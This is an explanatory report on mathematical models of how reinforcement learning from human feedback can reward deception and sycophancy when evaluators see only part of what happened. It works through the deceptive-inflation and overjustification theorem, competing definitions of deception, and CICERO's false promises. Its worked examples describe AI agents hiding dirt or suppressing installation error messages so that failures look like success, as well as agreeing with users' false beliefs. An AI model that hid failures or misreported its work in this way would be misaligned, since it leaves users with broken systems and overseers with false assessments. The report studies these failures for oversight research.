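# Formal models of deception and sycophancy learned from human feedback

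## Learning from human judgements and what evaluators cannot see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can specify in advance what makes an output good, as with summaries, where most people can tell which of two they prefer but hardly anyone could state a formula for a good one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the method with the success of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one stage in a longer process called post-training, which also includes instruction tuning, where a model learns from sample answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

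Evaluators, the people who supply the judgements, can judge only by what they see and know. A system rewarded according to their ratings may therefore learn to look better than it is. Several researchers have modelled this problem mathematically. They start from assumptions about how evaluators choose and derive when training can be expected to reward hidden failures, wasteful displays of effort, or agreement with a user's false beliefs.

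### Comparisons, a fitted reward and a penalty

Training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions (Lambert counts producing this model as the first step of RLHF). Evaluators then pick the better output in each of many pairs. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, usually a second neural network, which gives every output a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly, while a penalty keeps it close to the starting model.

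The theory uses several terms from reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; for a chatbot, it is the distribution over possible answers to a prompt. A trajectory is the series of states an agent passes through, for example while running commands or browsing the web. The return, written G, is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards sometimes counting for less. When the system gives a single answer, the return is the value of that answer. The theory measures how good a policy is by its expected return, which is the average of G over the trajectories the policy can produce, weighted by their probability.

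Real evaluators are inconsistent, so the models treat their choices as probabilities. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952. The chance that an evaluator prefers outcome A to outcome B is

P(A over B) = σ(α × [G(A) − G(B)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α measures how sharply the evaluator distinguishes better from worse. Suppose A is worth 5, B is worth 3 and α is 1. The difference is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the evaluator picks the better outcome about 88 times in 100. If α is 0.25, the evaluator picks it only about 62 times in 100. When two outcomes have equal value, the evaluator is always equally likely to pick either one.

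Developers fit the reward model by running this calculation backwards. Evaluators only compare outputs and don't rate them on an absolute scale, so developers look for the rewards r that make the recorded choices most probable. This means maximising the average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out. If evaluators chose A over B in 88 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 88/12, or 1.99.

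The last stage maximises the learned reward minus a penalty:

expected r − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

π is the policy in training, and π_base is the base policy, the model's distribution over answers before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under π and its probability under π_base, averaged over the answers π gives. It is zero if nothing has changed and becomes large when π relies on answers that π_base hardly ever gave. Developers want this penalty because the learned reward is only a proxy for what people value, and a policy optimised for it without limit will exploit its errors. The parameter β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β gives the penalty less weight.

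This problem has an exact solution, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses as its idealised picture of training. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the base policy gives two answers equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1, the better-scoring answer rises from 50% to 73%. The expected reward is then 0.73 and the penalty 0.11, for a total of 0.62. Keeping the base policy would give a total of 0.50, and always giving the better-scoring answer would give only 0.31, because the penalty would be 0.69. At β = 3, the optimum rises to 95%. The calculation is the same whether or not the reward is right, so it also raises the probability of a bad answer that scores well.

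### What an all-seeing evaluator would teach

Suppose first that the evaluator sees everything and chooses exactly by the Bradley-Terry formula. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that an unlimited supply of comparisons then determines the return of every possible trajectory, up to one constant added to all of them. This is because each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. If α is 1 and the evaluator prefers A to B 88.1% of the time and B to C 73.1% of the time, A's return is 2 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. The returns of A, B and C could then be 3, 1 and 0, or 103, 101 and 100, or any other set with the same spacing.

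The leftover constant raises the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from this result that the comparisons determine the optimal policy under full observation. The theorem treats α as known. If α were unknown, the scale of the returns would also be undetermined. That wouldn't change the best policy either, but under a KL penalty, doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling β.

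The result depends on the evaluator making mistakes. Someone who never erred would choose A over B and B over C every time, so the data would show only the order of the returns. The order is not enough to compare policies when outcomes are uncertain. For example, one policy might always produce B, while a second produces A half the time and C the other half. If A, B and C have returns of 3, 1 and 0, the second policy averages 1.5 and beats the first. It loses if the returns are 3, 2 and 0, even though their order is the same. The frequency of mistakes reveals how big the differences are, but Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise carry no such information. They also note that real data sets are finite and that real people seldom behave quite as a learning algorithm assumes.

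So the theorem gives no assurance about actual training, but it is useful for comparison. If bad behaviour appears when the evaluator loses only the full view, with data still unlimited and the evaluator still well-behaved, then the missing view caused it.

### Events nobody saw, and facts nobody knew

In practice, evaluators rarely see everything that happened or everything that makes an answer good. This is called partial observability. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT reading web pages to answer a question. The user never opens those pages but can still press thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such feedback. Software agents also call tools and run commands in the background. Even a complete record may be a log of thousands of lines, which an evaluator with a few minutes per comparison will not read.

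That definition covers two rather different situations. In the first, an agent reports that it ran all the tests on a program and that they passed. The evaluator could find out whether it ran them by reading the log, so showing more of the system's work would solve the problem. In the second, a chatbot states the maximum safe dose of a drug. The evaluator has read the whole answer and there is no log to check, but they still do not know whether the figure is correct. They would need to consult a reference book or a pharmacist.

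An evaluator who skipped the log knows that they are missing information and can be suspicious, but an evaluator with a misconception is usually unaware of it and may confidently mark down the correct answer.

Lang and colleagues' model best fits cases where the evaluator does not see some events. The evaluator observes part of a trajectory, forms a belief about the rest, and compares outcomes by their expected return under that belief. Lang and colleagues mention lack of understanding as another reason a lie might go unnoticed, but they assume that what the evaluator observes depends only on the state of the world and not directly on the system's actions. This assumption excludes a system that simply tells people how things went, even though most of what a chatbot does is tell people things. Shapira and colleagues start from how often evaluators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting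 one, and do not model how the evaluator came to see or miss anything.

### Two words that need a definition

In ordinary speech, a person deceives someone by saying what they know to be untrue in order to be believed. Applying this definition to an AI system requires deciding whether the system has beliefs and desires. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid that question by defining deception by its effect. On their definition, a system deceives if it systematically produces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than truth. The false beliefs must follow a regular pattern that makes sense as a way of achieving that outcome, which is often whatever training rewarded. The paper excludes false statements that chatbots make up, because these on their own involve no systematic manipulation.

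One of their cases is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there. Such false promises meet the definition from effect if they recur and help to win games. Park and colleagues nevertheless call the move premeditated, which suggests how hard it is to keep intention out of the description.

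The formal models have to define deception by its effect, because they contain probabilities and rewards but nothing that could count as a motive. Lang and colleagues build on this definition when they define deceptive inflation, which is roughly when a system's apparent performance rises and the evaluator overestimates its performance more. A proof of deception in this sense doesn't show whether a system plans, or represents the truth at all. Ward and colleagues, whom Lang and colleagues cite, give a separate formal account that includes intention.

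This report follows Shapira and colleagues in using "sycophancy" to mean endorsing a user's stated or implied false belief. They measure it as the average rate of agreement on a set of prompts that all convey a false belief, either stated outright or assumed in a question, such as why experts lie about climate change. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* in which a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the answer. A model that replies 5 is sycophantic, but if the user had said 6, replying 6 would be genuine agreement. The researchers count only questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no view, to avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy.

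Park and colleagues list sycophancy as a form of deception. It fits that category a little loosely, since the user already held the false belief and the system only confirms it.

Other definitions of sycophancy are broader. *Pander Score* (2026) measures whether a model's support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent stance further than any new evidence from the user justifies, so a model can pander even when the claim is true. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a factual error; its criterion is whether affirming the user has displaced independent judgement. These broader definitions catch real failures, for example on moral questions with no agreed answer, but the narrow definition has the advantage of being checkable against a fact.

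Flattery is different from agreement. In the sum above, the model could call the user brilliant and still answer 6, or answer 5 without any praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two also differ inside models. They extracted the direction in a model's internal activity associated with each behaviour, then strengthened or weakened it while the model was answering. Strengthening the direction for sycophantic agreement increased that behaviour but left praise and genuine agreement nearly unchanged, and changing the direction for praise had a similarly selective effect. Their main tests used simple sums and factual statements, so the separation may be less clean in ordinary conversation, although they report that it persisted on a benchmark of longer, unscripted dialogues.

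Flattery is also harder to pin down, because someone has to decide how much praise a person deserved. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, score a response by how far its praise exceeds what the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability warrant. They found excessive praise in 15.1% of responses from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Rates also varied widely by subject, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraising in 41.9% of responses to moral reasoning and 0.3% of responses to chemistry questions. Two experienced schoolteachers who judged the same kind of material agreed only moderately (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Sycophancy here therefore refers only to answers about facts, because a model of training that has to specify which answers are false does not need this extra source of dispute.

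### What should training produce?

Evaluators reward truthfulness as well as agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the evaluators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but truthfulness also counted in an answer's favour. A later paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), analysed three data sets and found a fairly weak preference for agreement. The more agreeable answer was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set and only 1.5 in another, and these figures include the many cases in which the user was right.

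A weak preference in the data can still have a strong effect on the trained model, because optimisation can enlarge a small difference in reward. Whether an evaluator's blind spot leads to concealment depends on what the evaluator assumes about the part they did not see. Given what evaluators see and prefer, what behaviour should training produce, and how much of it?

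## How a partial view rewards inflated or over-explained work

Suppose a robot cleans a house while its owner is at work. It can clean thoroughly, pulling out the washing machine to mop behind it, or it can wipe the visible surfaces and push the dirt under the sofa. A thorough clean is worth 8 to the owner if all goes well, but half the time a hose comes loose and leaks, and the result is worth only 4. A superficial clean is always worth 5. These are the true returns, the values the owner would assign if she knew everything. Thorough cleaning averages 6, so it is the better policy.

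The owner comes home, looks around and compares today's result with another day's, without knowing everything. Lang and colleagues model how such comparisons shape what a system learns.

### From what happened to what training rewards

In the model, an observation function O turns each trajectory s into what the evaluator sees, O(s). Different trajectories can produce the same observation. Here, a successful thorough clean and a superficial clean both leave a tidy, dry room, while a leak leaves a puddle. The robot has access to the full state of the house.

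The evaluator then forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that trajectory s happened given observation o. Suppose the owner thinks there is an 80% chance that the robot cleans thoroughly. Before she opens the door, she gives 40% to a successful thorough clean, 40% to a thorough clean that ends in a leak, and 20% to a superficial clean. A dry floor rules out the leak, so she now thinks a thorough clean is twice as likely as a superficial one. This update follows Bayes' rule, but Lang and colleagues' results hold for any belief whose probabilities sum to one, even an unreasonable one.

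She values an observation at its expected return under that belief:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all trajectories s.

A tidy room is worth 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 5 = 7 to her, and a puddle is worth 4, since only thorough cleaning causes one. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these values in place of the true returns, so if α is 1, she prefers a tidy room to a puddle about 95% of the time.

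Standard RLHF fits a reward to these choices as though she had seen the whole trajectories. From the 95%, the developer's software infers that a superficial clean is worth 3 more than a leak, when the true difference is 1. She can't tell the two tidy rooms apart, so she picks either one half the time, and the software infers that a thorough clean and a superficial one are equally good. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted return is, up to a constant,

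G_obs(s) = V(O(s)).

This is the apparent return. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average apparent return:

J_obs(π) = average of G_obs(s) over the trajectories that π produces.

The right target is J(π), the same average with G in place of G_obs. J weights each true return by how often its trajectory happens, whereas J_obs weights it by the average probability the evaluator gives that trajectory. Thorough cleaning has J = 6 and J_obs = (7 + 4) / 2 = 5.5, while superficial cleaning has J = 5 and J_obs = 7. Training therefore favours superficial cleaning, which hides the dirt.

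Inferring G_obs from choices requires deterministic observations, meaning that each trajectory always produces the same observation. Suppose instead that the owner looks into the kitchen on only half of the days with a leak, and her beliefs stay the same. The apparent value of a leak is then either 7 or 4, with an average of 5.5, which is 1.5 below a tidy room. She would prefer the leak to a superficial clean 50% of the time when she misses the puddle and 5% of the time when she sees it, or about 27% overall. The log-odds of 27% are −0.98, not −1.5, because the sigmoid is curved and averaging choice probabilities therefore isn't the same as averaging values.

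Lang and colleagues also assume that the software scores whole trajectories. Scott Emmons, who helped develop the theory, told Filan in the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that this matters because software that valued each state separately might learn that evaluators liked the finished work and not the accompanying display. A policy could then drop the display.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model an evaluator's beliefs about features, such as how clean the floor is or whether a proof is correct. These replace a probability distribution over every possible sequence of events in a house, which nobody really holds. The evaluator multiplies how much of each feature they think is present by how much they value it, and adds up the results. This version also covers an evaluator who reads every line of a proof and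 still misjudges whether it is correct. Lang and Forré cite a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had grasped the ball and rewarded the wrong behaviour.

### Two errors and four ways to change them

For a single trajectory, Lang and colleagues define

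- overestimation error: E+(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s));
- underestimation error: E−(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

At most one of these two errors is above zero for any trajectory, since the evaluator can't both overvalue and undervalue the same outcome. E+(π) and E−(π) are the average overestimation and underestimation errors over the trajectories that policy π produces. Under thorough cleaning, a successful day is worth 8 and looks like 7, and the owner values a leak correctly, so the average underestimation error is 0.5 and the average overestimation error is 0. Under superficial cleaning, every day is worth 5 and looks like 7, so the average overestimation error is 2 and the average underestimation error is 0.

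A change of policy can raise or lower either error.

| Change | Accuracy of the owner's estimate | Apparent return, for the same true return | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation rises | Falls | Rises | The robot pushes dirt under the sofa |
| Overestimation falls | Rises | Falls | It leaves dirt it could not remove in plain view |
| Underestimation rises | Falls | Falls | It cleans a cupboard the owner never opens |
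| Underestimation falls | Rises | Rises | It leaves the clean cupboard open for her to see |

Lang and colleagues call a change misleading if it makes the estimate less accurate and informing if it makes it more accurate. Training on J_obs favours whatever makes the work look better, so it encourages both more overestimation, which is misleading, and less underestimation, which is informing.

They then define two failures, both relative to a reference policy π_ref:

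- π shows **deceptive inflation** if E+(π) > E+(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
- π shows **overjustification** if E−(π) < E−(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

Overjustification needs the second condition because telling people about good work is usually welcome. It becomes a failure when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Going through the old work for the full hour informs the advisor better but leaves no time to plan.

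Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling in economics, where someone accepts a loss to prove a quality they really have. Emmons pointed out that here the human bears the loss, while the system gets the better rating. He described overjustification as partly a burden people accept for being cautious and partly a force working against deception, rather than as a new danger. It works against deception because the same training that rewards hiding bad work also rewards revealing good work.

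### The proof

Lang and colleagues' main theorem, Theorem 4.5, compares a policy π* that maximises true performance, J, with a policy π_obs that maximises apparent performance, J_obs. Neither policy maximises both. If observations are deterministic, so that RLHF maximises J_obs, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof begins with a single trajectory. If G_obs(s) is above G(s), then E+(s) is the difference and E−(s) is zero. If it is below, E+(s) is zero and E−(s) is the size of the shortfall. If they are equal, both errors are zero. In every case

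E+(s) − E−(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s).

Averaging both sides over the trajectories of any policy π gives

E+(π) − E−(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).  (1)

Since π_obs is optimal in appearance and π* is not, J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*) is above zero. Since π* is optimal in truth and π_obs is not, J(π*) − J(π_obs) is also above zero. Adding the two and grouping the terms by policy gives

[J_obs(π_obs) − J(π_obs)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)] > 0.

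Equation (1) turns each bracket into a difference between errors. Grouping again by type of error gives

[E+(π_obs) − E+(π*)] + [E−(π*) − E−(π_obs)] > 0.

The two brackets have a positive sum, so at least one of them is positive. If the first is positive, π_obs has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs than π*, so it shows deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π_obs has a lower underestimation error and a lower J than π*, so it shows overjustification.

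In the cleaning robot example, the superficial policy looks 1.5 better (7 against 5.5) but is actually 1 worse (5 against 6), and these two differences add up to 2.5. The overestimation error rises by 2 and the underestimation error falls by 0.5, which also add up to 2.5. Both brackets are positive, so this robot shows both failures.

The robot meets the definition of overjustification only because it has stopped doing the good work that the owner used to undervalue. This is a little odd, because the robot explains nothing. The student who talks for an hour is a natural example of overjustification, but the definition is broader.

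The theorem also needs the condition that π* is not also optimal in appearance. Suppose the hose never leaks and the owner trusts the robot completely. Both ways of cleaning then have an apparent return of 8, so RLHF could produce either. If it produces the superficial robot, the owner overestimates every clean by 3. This is not deceptive inflation, because the apparent return hasn't risen, and it is not overjustification, because the owner never underestimated the cleaning. The appendix to Lang and colleagues' paper restates the theorem without the condition, and this example contradicts that version. The theorem therefore doesn't cover hidden failures that look exactly as good as success, although they are an ordinary kind of deception.

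### Other training methods, and the penalty

Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, to adjust the language model directly so that its probabilities fit the evaluators' choices. Lang and colleagues argue that the same problem arises. DPO is a special case of inverse preference learning, which Hejna and Sadigh proved converges to a policy that maximises the implicit reward that best matches the choices. If evaluators based their choices on partial observations, the return implied by that reward is again G_obs.

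The theorem compares policies that maximise J_obs or J outright, whereas real training includes a KL penalty. Part of the argument survives the penalty. Let a be the best policy for J_obs minus the penalty and b the best policy for J minus the same penalty. Then a does at least as well as b on the first objective, and b does at least as well as a on the second. When we add these two inequalities, the penalties cancel, leaving

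J_obs(a) − J(a) ≥ J_obs(b) − J(b).

By equation (1), overestimation minus underestimation is at least as large under a as under b. If the difference is strictly larger under a, training on appearances must have raised overestimation or lowered underestimation. But a may have stayed closer to the base policy, so it need not look better than b or actually be worse. The separate conditions on J_obs and J in the two definitions may therefore fail.

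### An identity that holds for any proxy

After defining G_obs, the proof does not use beliefs, observations or human beings. The same result holds if any other function H replaces G_obs, such as the weight of dust in the robot's bag. If H − G counts as overestimation when positive and underestimation when negative, a policy that gains on H and loses on G must raise overestimation or lower underestimation. The proof supports what Emmons told Filan, which was that he wanted to check the mathematics but thought the trade-off depended only on the tension between how good people think the world is and how good it is, not on RLHF.

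*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the belief model and restates the result for any reward based on a partial observation. It defines a policy's evaluation error as J_obs minus J. If π_obs maximizes J_obs but not J, its evaluation error exceeds that of π* by at least the true return it loses relative to π*. In the house example, the evaluation error is 2.5 higher and the true return is 1 lower. This version also covers ties because it doesn't classify the failure.

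The theorem is bookkeeping, and no experiment could contradict equation (1). An experiment could contradict the belief model, which identifies the proxy that RLHF maximises. The model implies that outcomes which look the same get the same score, that no observation can score higher than the best outcome the evaluator considers possible, and that a change in the evaluator's trust changes what training rewards, even if the system's options and the evaluator's values stay the same. Lang and colleagues' two software-installation cases depend on the third implication, with a trusting evaluator rewarding hidden errors and a suspicious one rewarding long logs.

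The theorem doesn't establish which of the two failures will occur or how large it will be, and even a loss of a hundredth of a point would satisfy it. Overestimation alone also doesn't show that training has gone wrong. In one case constructed by Lang and colleagues, training finds the best policy although the evaluator overrates it. In another, there are four options, and the evaluator can tell one pair from the other but can't tell apart the options within a pair. Suppose the first pair is worth 10 and −20, the second is worth 6 and 5, and the evaluator thinks the options within each pair are equally likely. The first pair then looks worth −5 and the second 5.5. Training settles on the option worth 6 (in their version, the other option in that pair carries a small risk of disaster). The evaluator underrates this option, but it is still worth 4 less than the best one, which the evaluator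 can't tell from the one worth −20.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) suppose that a person values several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. If the machine settles at a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could score higher by lowering a missing attribute further and using the freed resources to increase one that its objective includes.

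They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because the others are harder to measure. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four stand at 5, so a brief trial would make the objective look successful. If the lowest possible value is 0, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

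Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the damage can be unlimited. Roughly, this happens if keeping the total value above any given level confines every attribute to a bounded range, and if the attributes missing from the objective can fall far enough. A small error in the objective can also cause a very large loss. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at a useful intermediate goal or go on to a final goal with a very large reward. After reaching the final goal, it spends a long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate goal, the policy with the best average proxy score stays there and never reaches the final goal.

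The robot's owner cares about the floor under the sofa, and her guess about it enters G_obs. But her guess depends only on what she sees, so the robot gains nothing by cleaning there, just as if she had left that floor out of the objective. The main difference is that Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't require competition for resources. When hidden and visible work do compete for the robot's time, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument gives a reason to expect the robot to neglect the hidden work altogether.

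### Evaluators who know what to expect

Lang and colleagues prove one exception, in which J_obs equals J for every policy. The evaluator must know exactly which policy produced each trajectory, understand how the environment works and update by Bayes' rule. Suppose the owner knows that today's robot always cleans thoroughly. A tidy room is then worth 8 to her and a puddle 4, an average of 6. If she knows that the robot is always superficial, a tidy room is worth 5. Both averages are correct, and the thorough robot scores higher. In general, averaging her beliefs over the observations the policy really produces gives the true distribution of outcomes. She could even rate the policy correctly without any observations, using only what she knows of it.

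Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, but evaluators do learn from experience, which could bring them closer to meeting the conditions. Suppose training has produced the superficial robot, and the owner moves the sofa every day for a month. She learns that a tidy room means hidden dirt and now values it at 5. The developer then retrains the robot on her new comparisons. Superficial cleaning now scores 5, and thorough cleaning scores (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5, because she also assumes there is dirt under the sofa on the days when there is none. Training still favours the superficial robot. The exception requires her belief to be correct for both robots, but it is correct only for the superficial one.

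No intermediate level of trust would help the owner. If she gives probability q to a thorough clean when she sees a tidy room, superficial cleaning scores 5 + 3q and thorough cleaning scores 4.5 + 1.5q, which is lower for every q between 0 and 1. Lang and colleagues show that the problem can be worse. With a third robot that always floods the kitchen, training picks the superficial robot if the owner's choices favour tidy rooms and the flooding robot if they favour puddles. No way of choosing between the two observations makes training prefer the thorough robot.

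In other settings, changing the evaluators' beliefs can help, but the right belief is hard to find. Filan noted that if evaluators expect deception, the system will over-explain itself, and if they don't, it may deceive them. An accurate belief has to predict the behaviour that training on that belief will produce. People also give their ratings before training has finished, when the system's behaviour is still about to change. Emmons said that he and his colleagues had considered evaluators who choose their beliefs strategically to get a better result, rather than believing what is most likely.

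People also learn from experience only about facts they eventually observe. The owner found the dirt because she moved the sofa, and someone who never moves the sofa can rate the robot for years without finding out.

### Is this deception?

After her month of moving the sofa, the owner values the robot's work correctly, although the robot still hides dirt. Her overestimation error is zero, so the robot is no longer deceptive under Lang and colleagues' definition. Her average underestimation error for the thorough robot would now be 1.5, so relative to that robot, the superficial one shows only overjustification. Deception under this definition therefore depends on the evaluator's beliefs as well as the system's behaviour.

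One may object that deception must be intentional, as *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines it. The paper uses structural causal games, which model how players' decisions affect one another. One player deceives another about a statement if the statement is false, the target believes it, the deceiver doesn't, and the deceiver intends to cause the target's decision. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a program that tests for this by working out beliefs and intentions from a model of the game and the players' policies, so even this stricter definition doesn't require anyone to look inside the system. But it does require a definite belief about a particular statement. An owner who thinks it 67% likely that the robot cleaned thoroughly may not count as believing it, although she overvalues the result by 2 points.

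Emmons told Filan that Lang and colleagues deliberately chose a definition of deception that was "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes". They count a system as deceptive if it learns by trial and error to do things that give people worse beliefs and benefit the system. Park and colleagues, whose definition Lang's group adapted, give a practical reason for a similar choice. They argue that the important question for reducing risk is whether a system behaves in ways that people would treat as deceptive in a human.

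The two conditions in deceptive inflation stand in for parts of Park and colleagues' definition, with overestimation representing the false belief and a higher J_obs representing the outcome that the system pursues. The second substitution is loose, because a policy that looks better mainly by revealing more good work would still count as deceptive inflation if it slightly raised overestimation as a side effect. Filan raised a related worry that if a robot opens the fridge door and the owner somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house, the robot seems innocent. Emmons replied that the definition fits intuition best when the policy is produced by optimisation. Training would not select for opening the fridge if doing so earned no extra reward, but if people gave more thumbs up whenever the door was open, training would produce robots that open fridges.

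The choice of reference policy also matters. Emmons mentioned a robot that does nothing while its owner wonders which name is on page 79 of the phone book. Reading the book aloud would leave her better informed, but it would be strange to call the idle robot deceptive. Counting only her beliefs about the return excludes facts she doesn't care about, and comparing with the truly optimal policy avoids requiring every system to be a perfect teacher. That comparison also means a system isn't deceptive if it misleads people less than the optimal policy would.

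The theorem and its proof would be the same if "deceptive inflation" were called "inflation", so the dispute doesn't affect what training rewards. Intention matters more for predicting what a system will do when circumstances change. Suppose the owner puts a camera under the sofa. A robot that learned by trial and error will keep pushing dirt there until further training stops it. A robot that understands what she can see and wants a good rating will find another place for the dirt the same day.

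## Two worked examples: a hidden error and a long log

In Lang and colleagues' two small examples, the kind of failure depends mostly on one number, the evaluator's guess about what a silent log means.

### An installation that may fail

An agent is setting up software on a user's computer. It installs the driver for an Nvidia graphics card and may then install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the card. The CUDA installation sometimes fails, and a failed attempt is worse than no attempt because it may break something else.

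The evaluator sees only a log of the messages that the agent's commands print. The agent can add `2> /dev/null` to a command to discard the command's error messages and keep its other output. A successful installation then still prints its usual message, but a failed one prints nothing, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver.

The driver is worth 1, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. A hidden failure costs a further r, because the evaluator dislikes not being told. With r = 1, the true returns are:

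| What happened | What the log shows about CUDA | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped after the driver | Nothing | 1 |
| CUDA installed | A success message | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | An error message | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| CUDA failed, error discarded | Nothing | 1 − 5 − 1 = −5 |

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log shows nothing about CUDA. If her suspicion is 0.5, such a log is worth 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2 to her.

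| Option | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Install, errors logged | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

Training selects the option that hides errors. Half the time, the evaluator sees an outcome worth −5 and values it at −2, so the average overestimation error is 1.5. It would be zero with errors logged, so this is deceptive inflation. (The agent could also do nothing, or try CUDA without the driver, which always fails, but neither option ever wins.)

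The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. A logged failure looks like −4. With suspicion s, a silent log looks like

s × (−4 − r) + (1 − s) × 1 = 1 − s(5 + r).

Hiding therefore earns a higher reward when 1 − s(5 + r) is above −4, or equivalently when s is below 5/(5 + r). This threshold doesn't depend on the chance of success. For r = 1, it is 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who is 80% sure that silence conceals a failure still values a silent log at −3.8, which is above −4, so she rewards hiding.

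A larger r lowers the switching point, which is 20% when r = 20. But the penalty affects what the agent learns only to the extent that the evaluator suspects a hidden failure. If she never suspects one, the agent learns from her choices to hide errors, however large the penalty is.

At a suspicion of 0.9, a silent log appears to be worth −4.4, and the hidden-error installation appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4.4) = 3.3. Training now selects the logged installation, which is the best option, so more suspicion completely solves the problem in this example.

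### When the agent should not try

Now suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. An attempt changes the return by 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 on average, so the agent should stop after the driver. (Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one third.)

| Option | True return | Apparent return, suspicion 0.5 | Apparent return, suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
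| Install, errors logged | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, errors hidden | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.4 | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.7 | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4.4) = −2.86 |

At a suspicion of 0.5, training again selects hiding. At 0.9, it selects the logged installation, so the agent attempts something that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding a failure. This is overjustification because the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 while the true return falls by 3.5.

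Training never selects stopping, the right option, however suspicious the evaluator is. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while the hidden-error installation leaves one only when it fails and otherwise produces a success message, which looks far better to the evaluator. Even if the evaluator suspects nothing, stopping appears to be worth 1 and the hidden-error installation appears to be worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 on average.

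### A log nobody wants to read

In the other case, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, NumPy's installation prints a message only if it fails, so the absence of a message could mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent never tried to install it. A verbose setting prints a long report, which the evaluator would rather not read.

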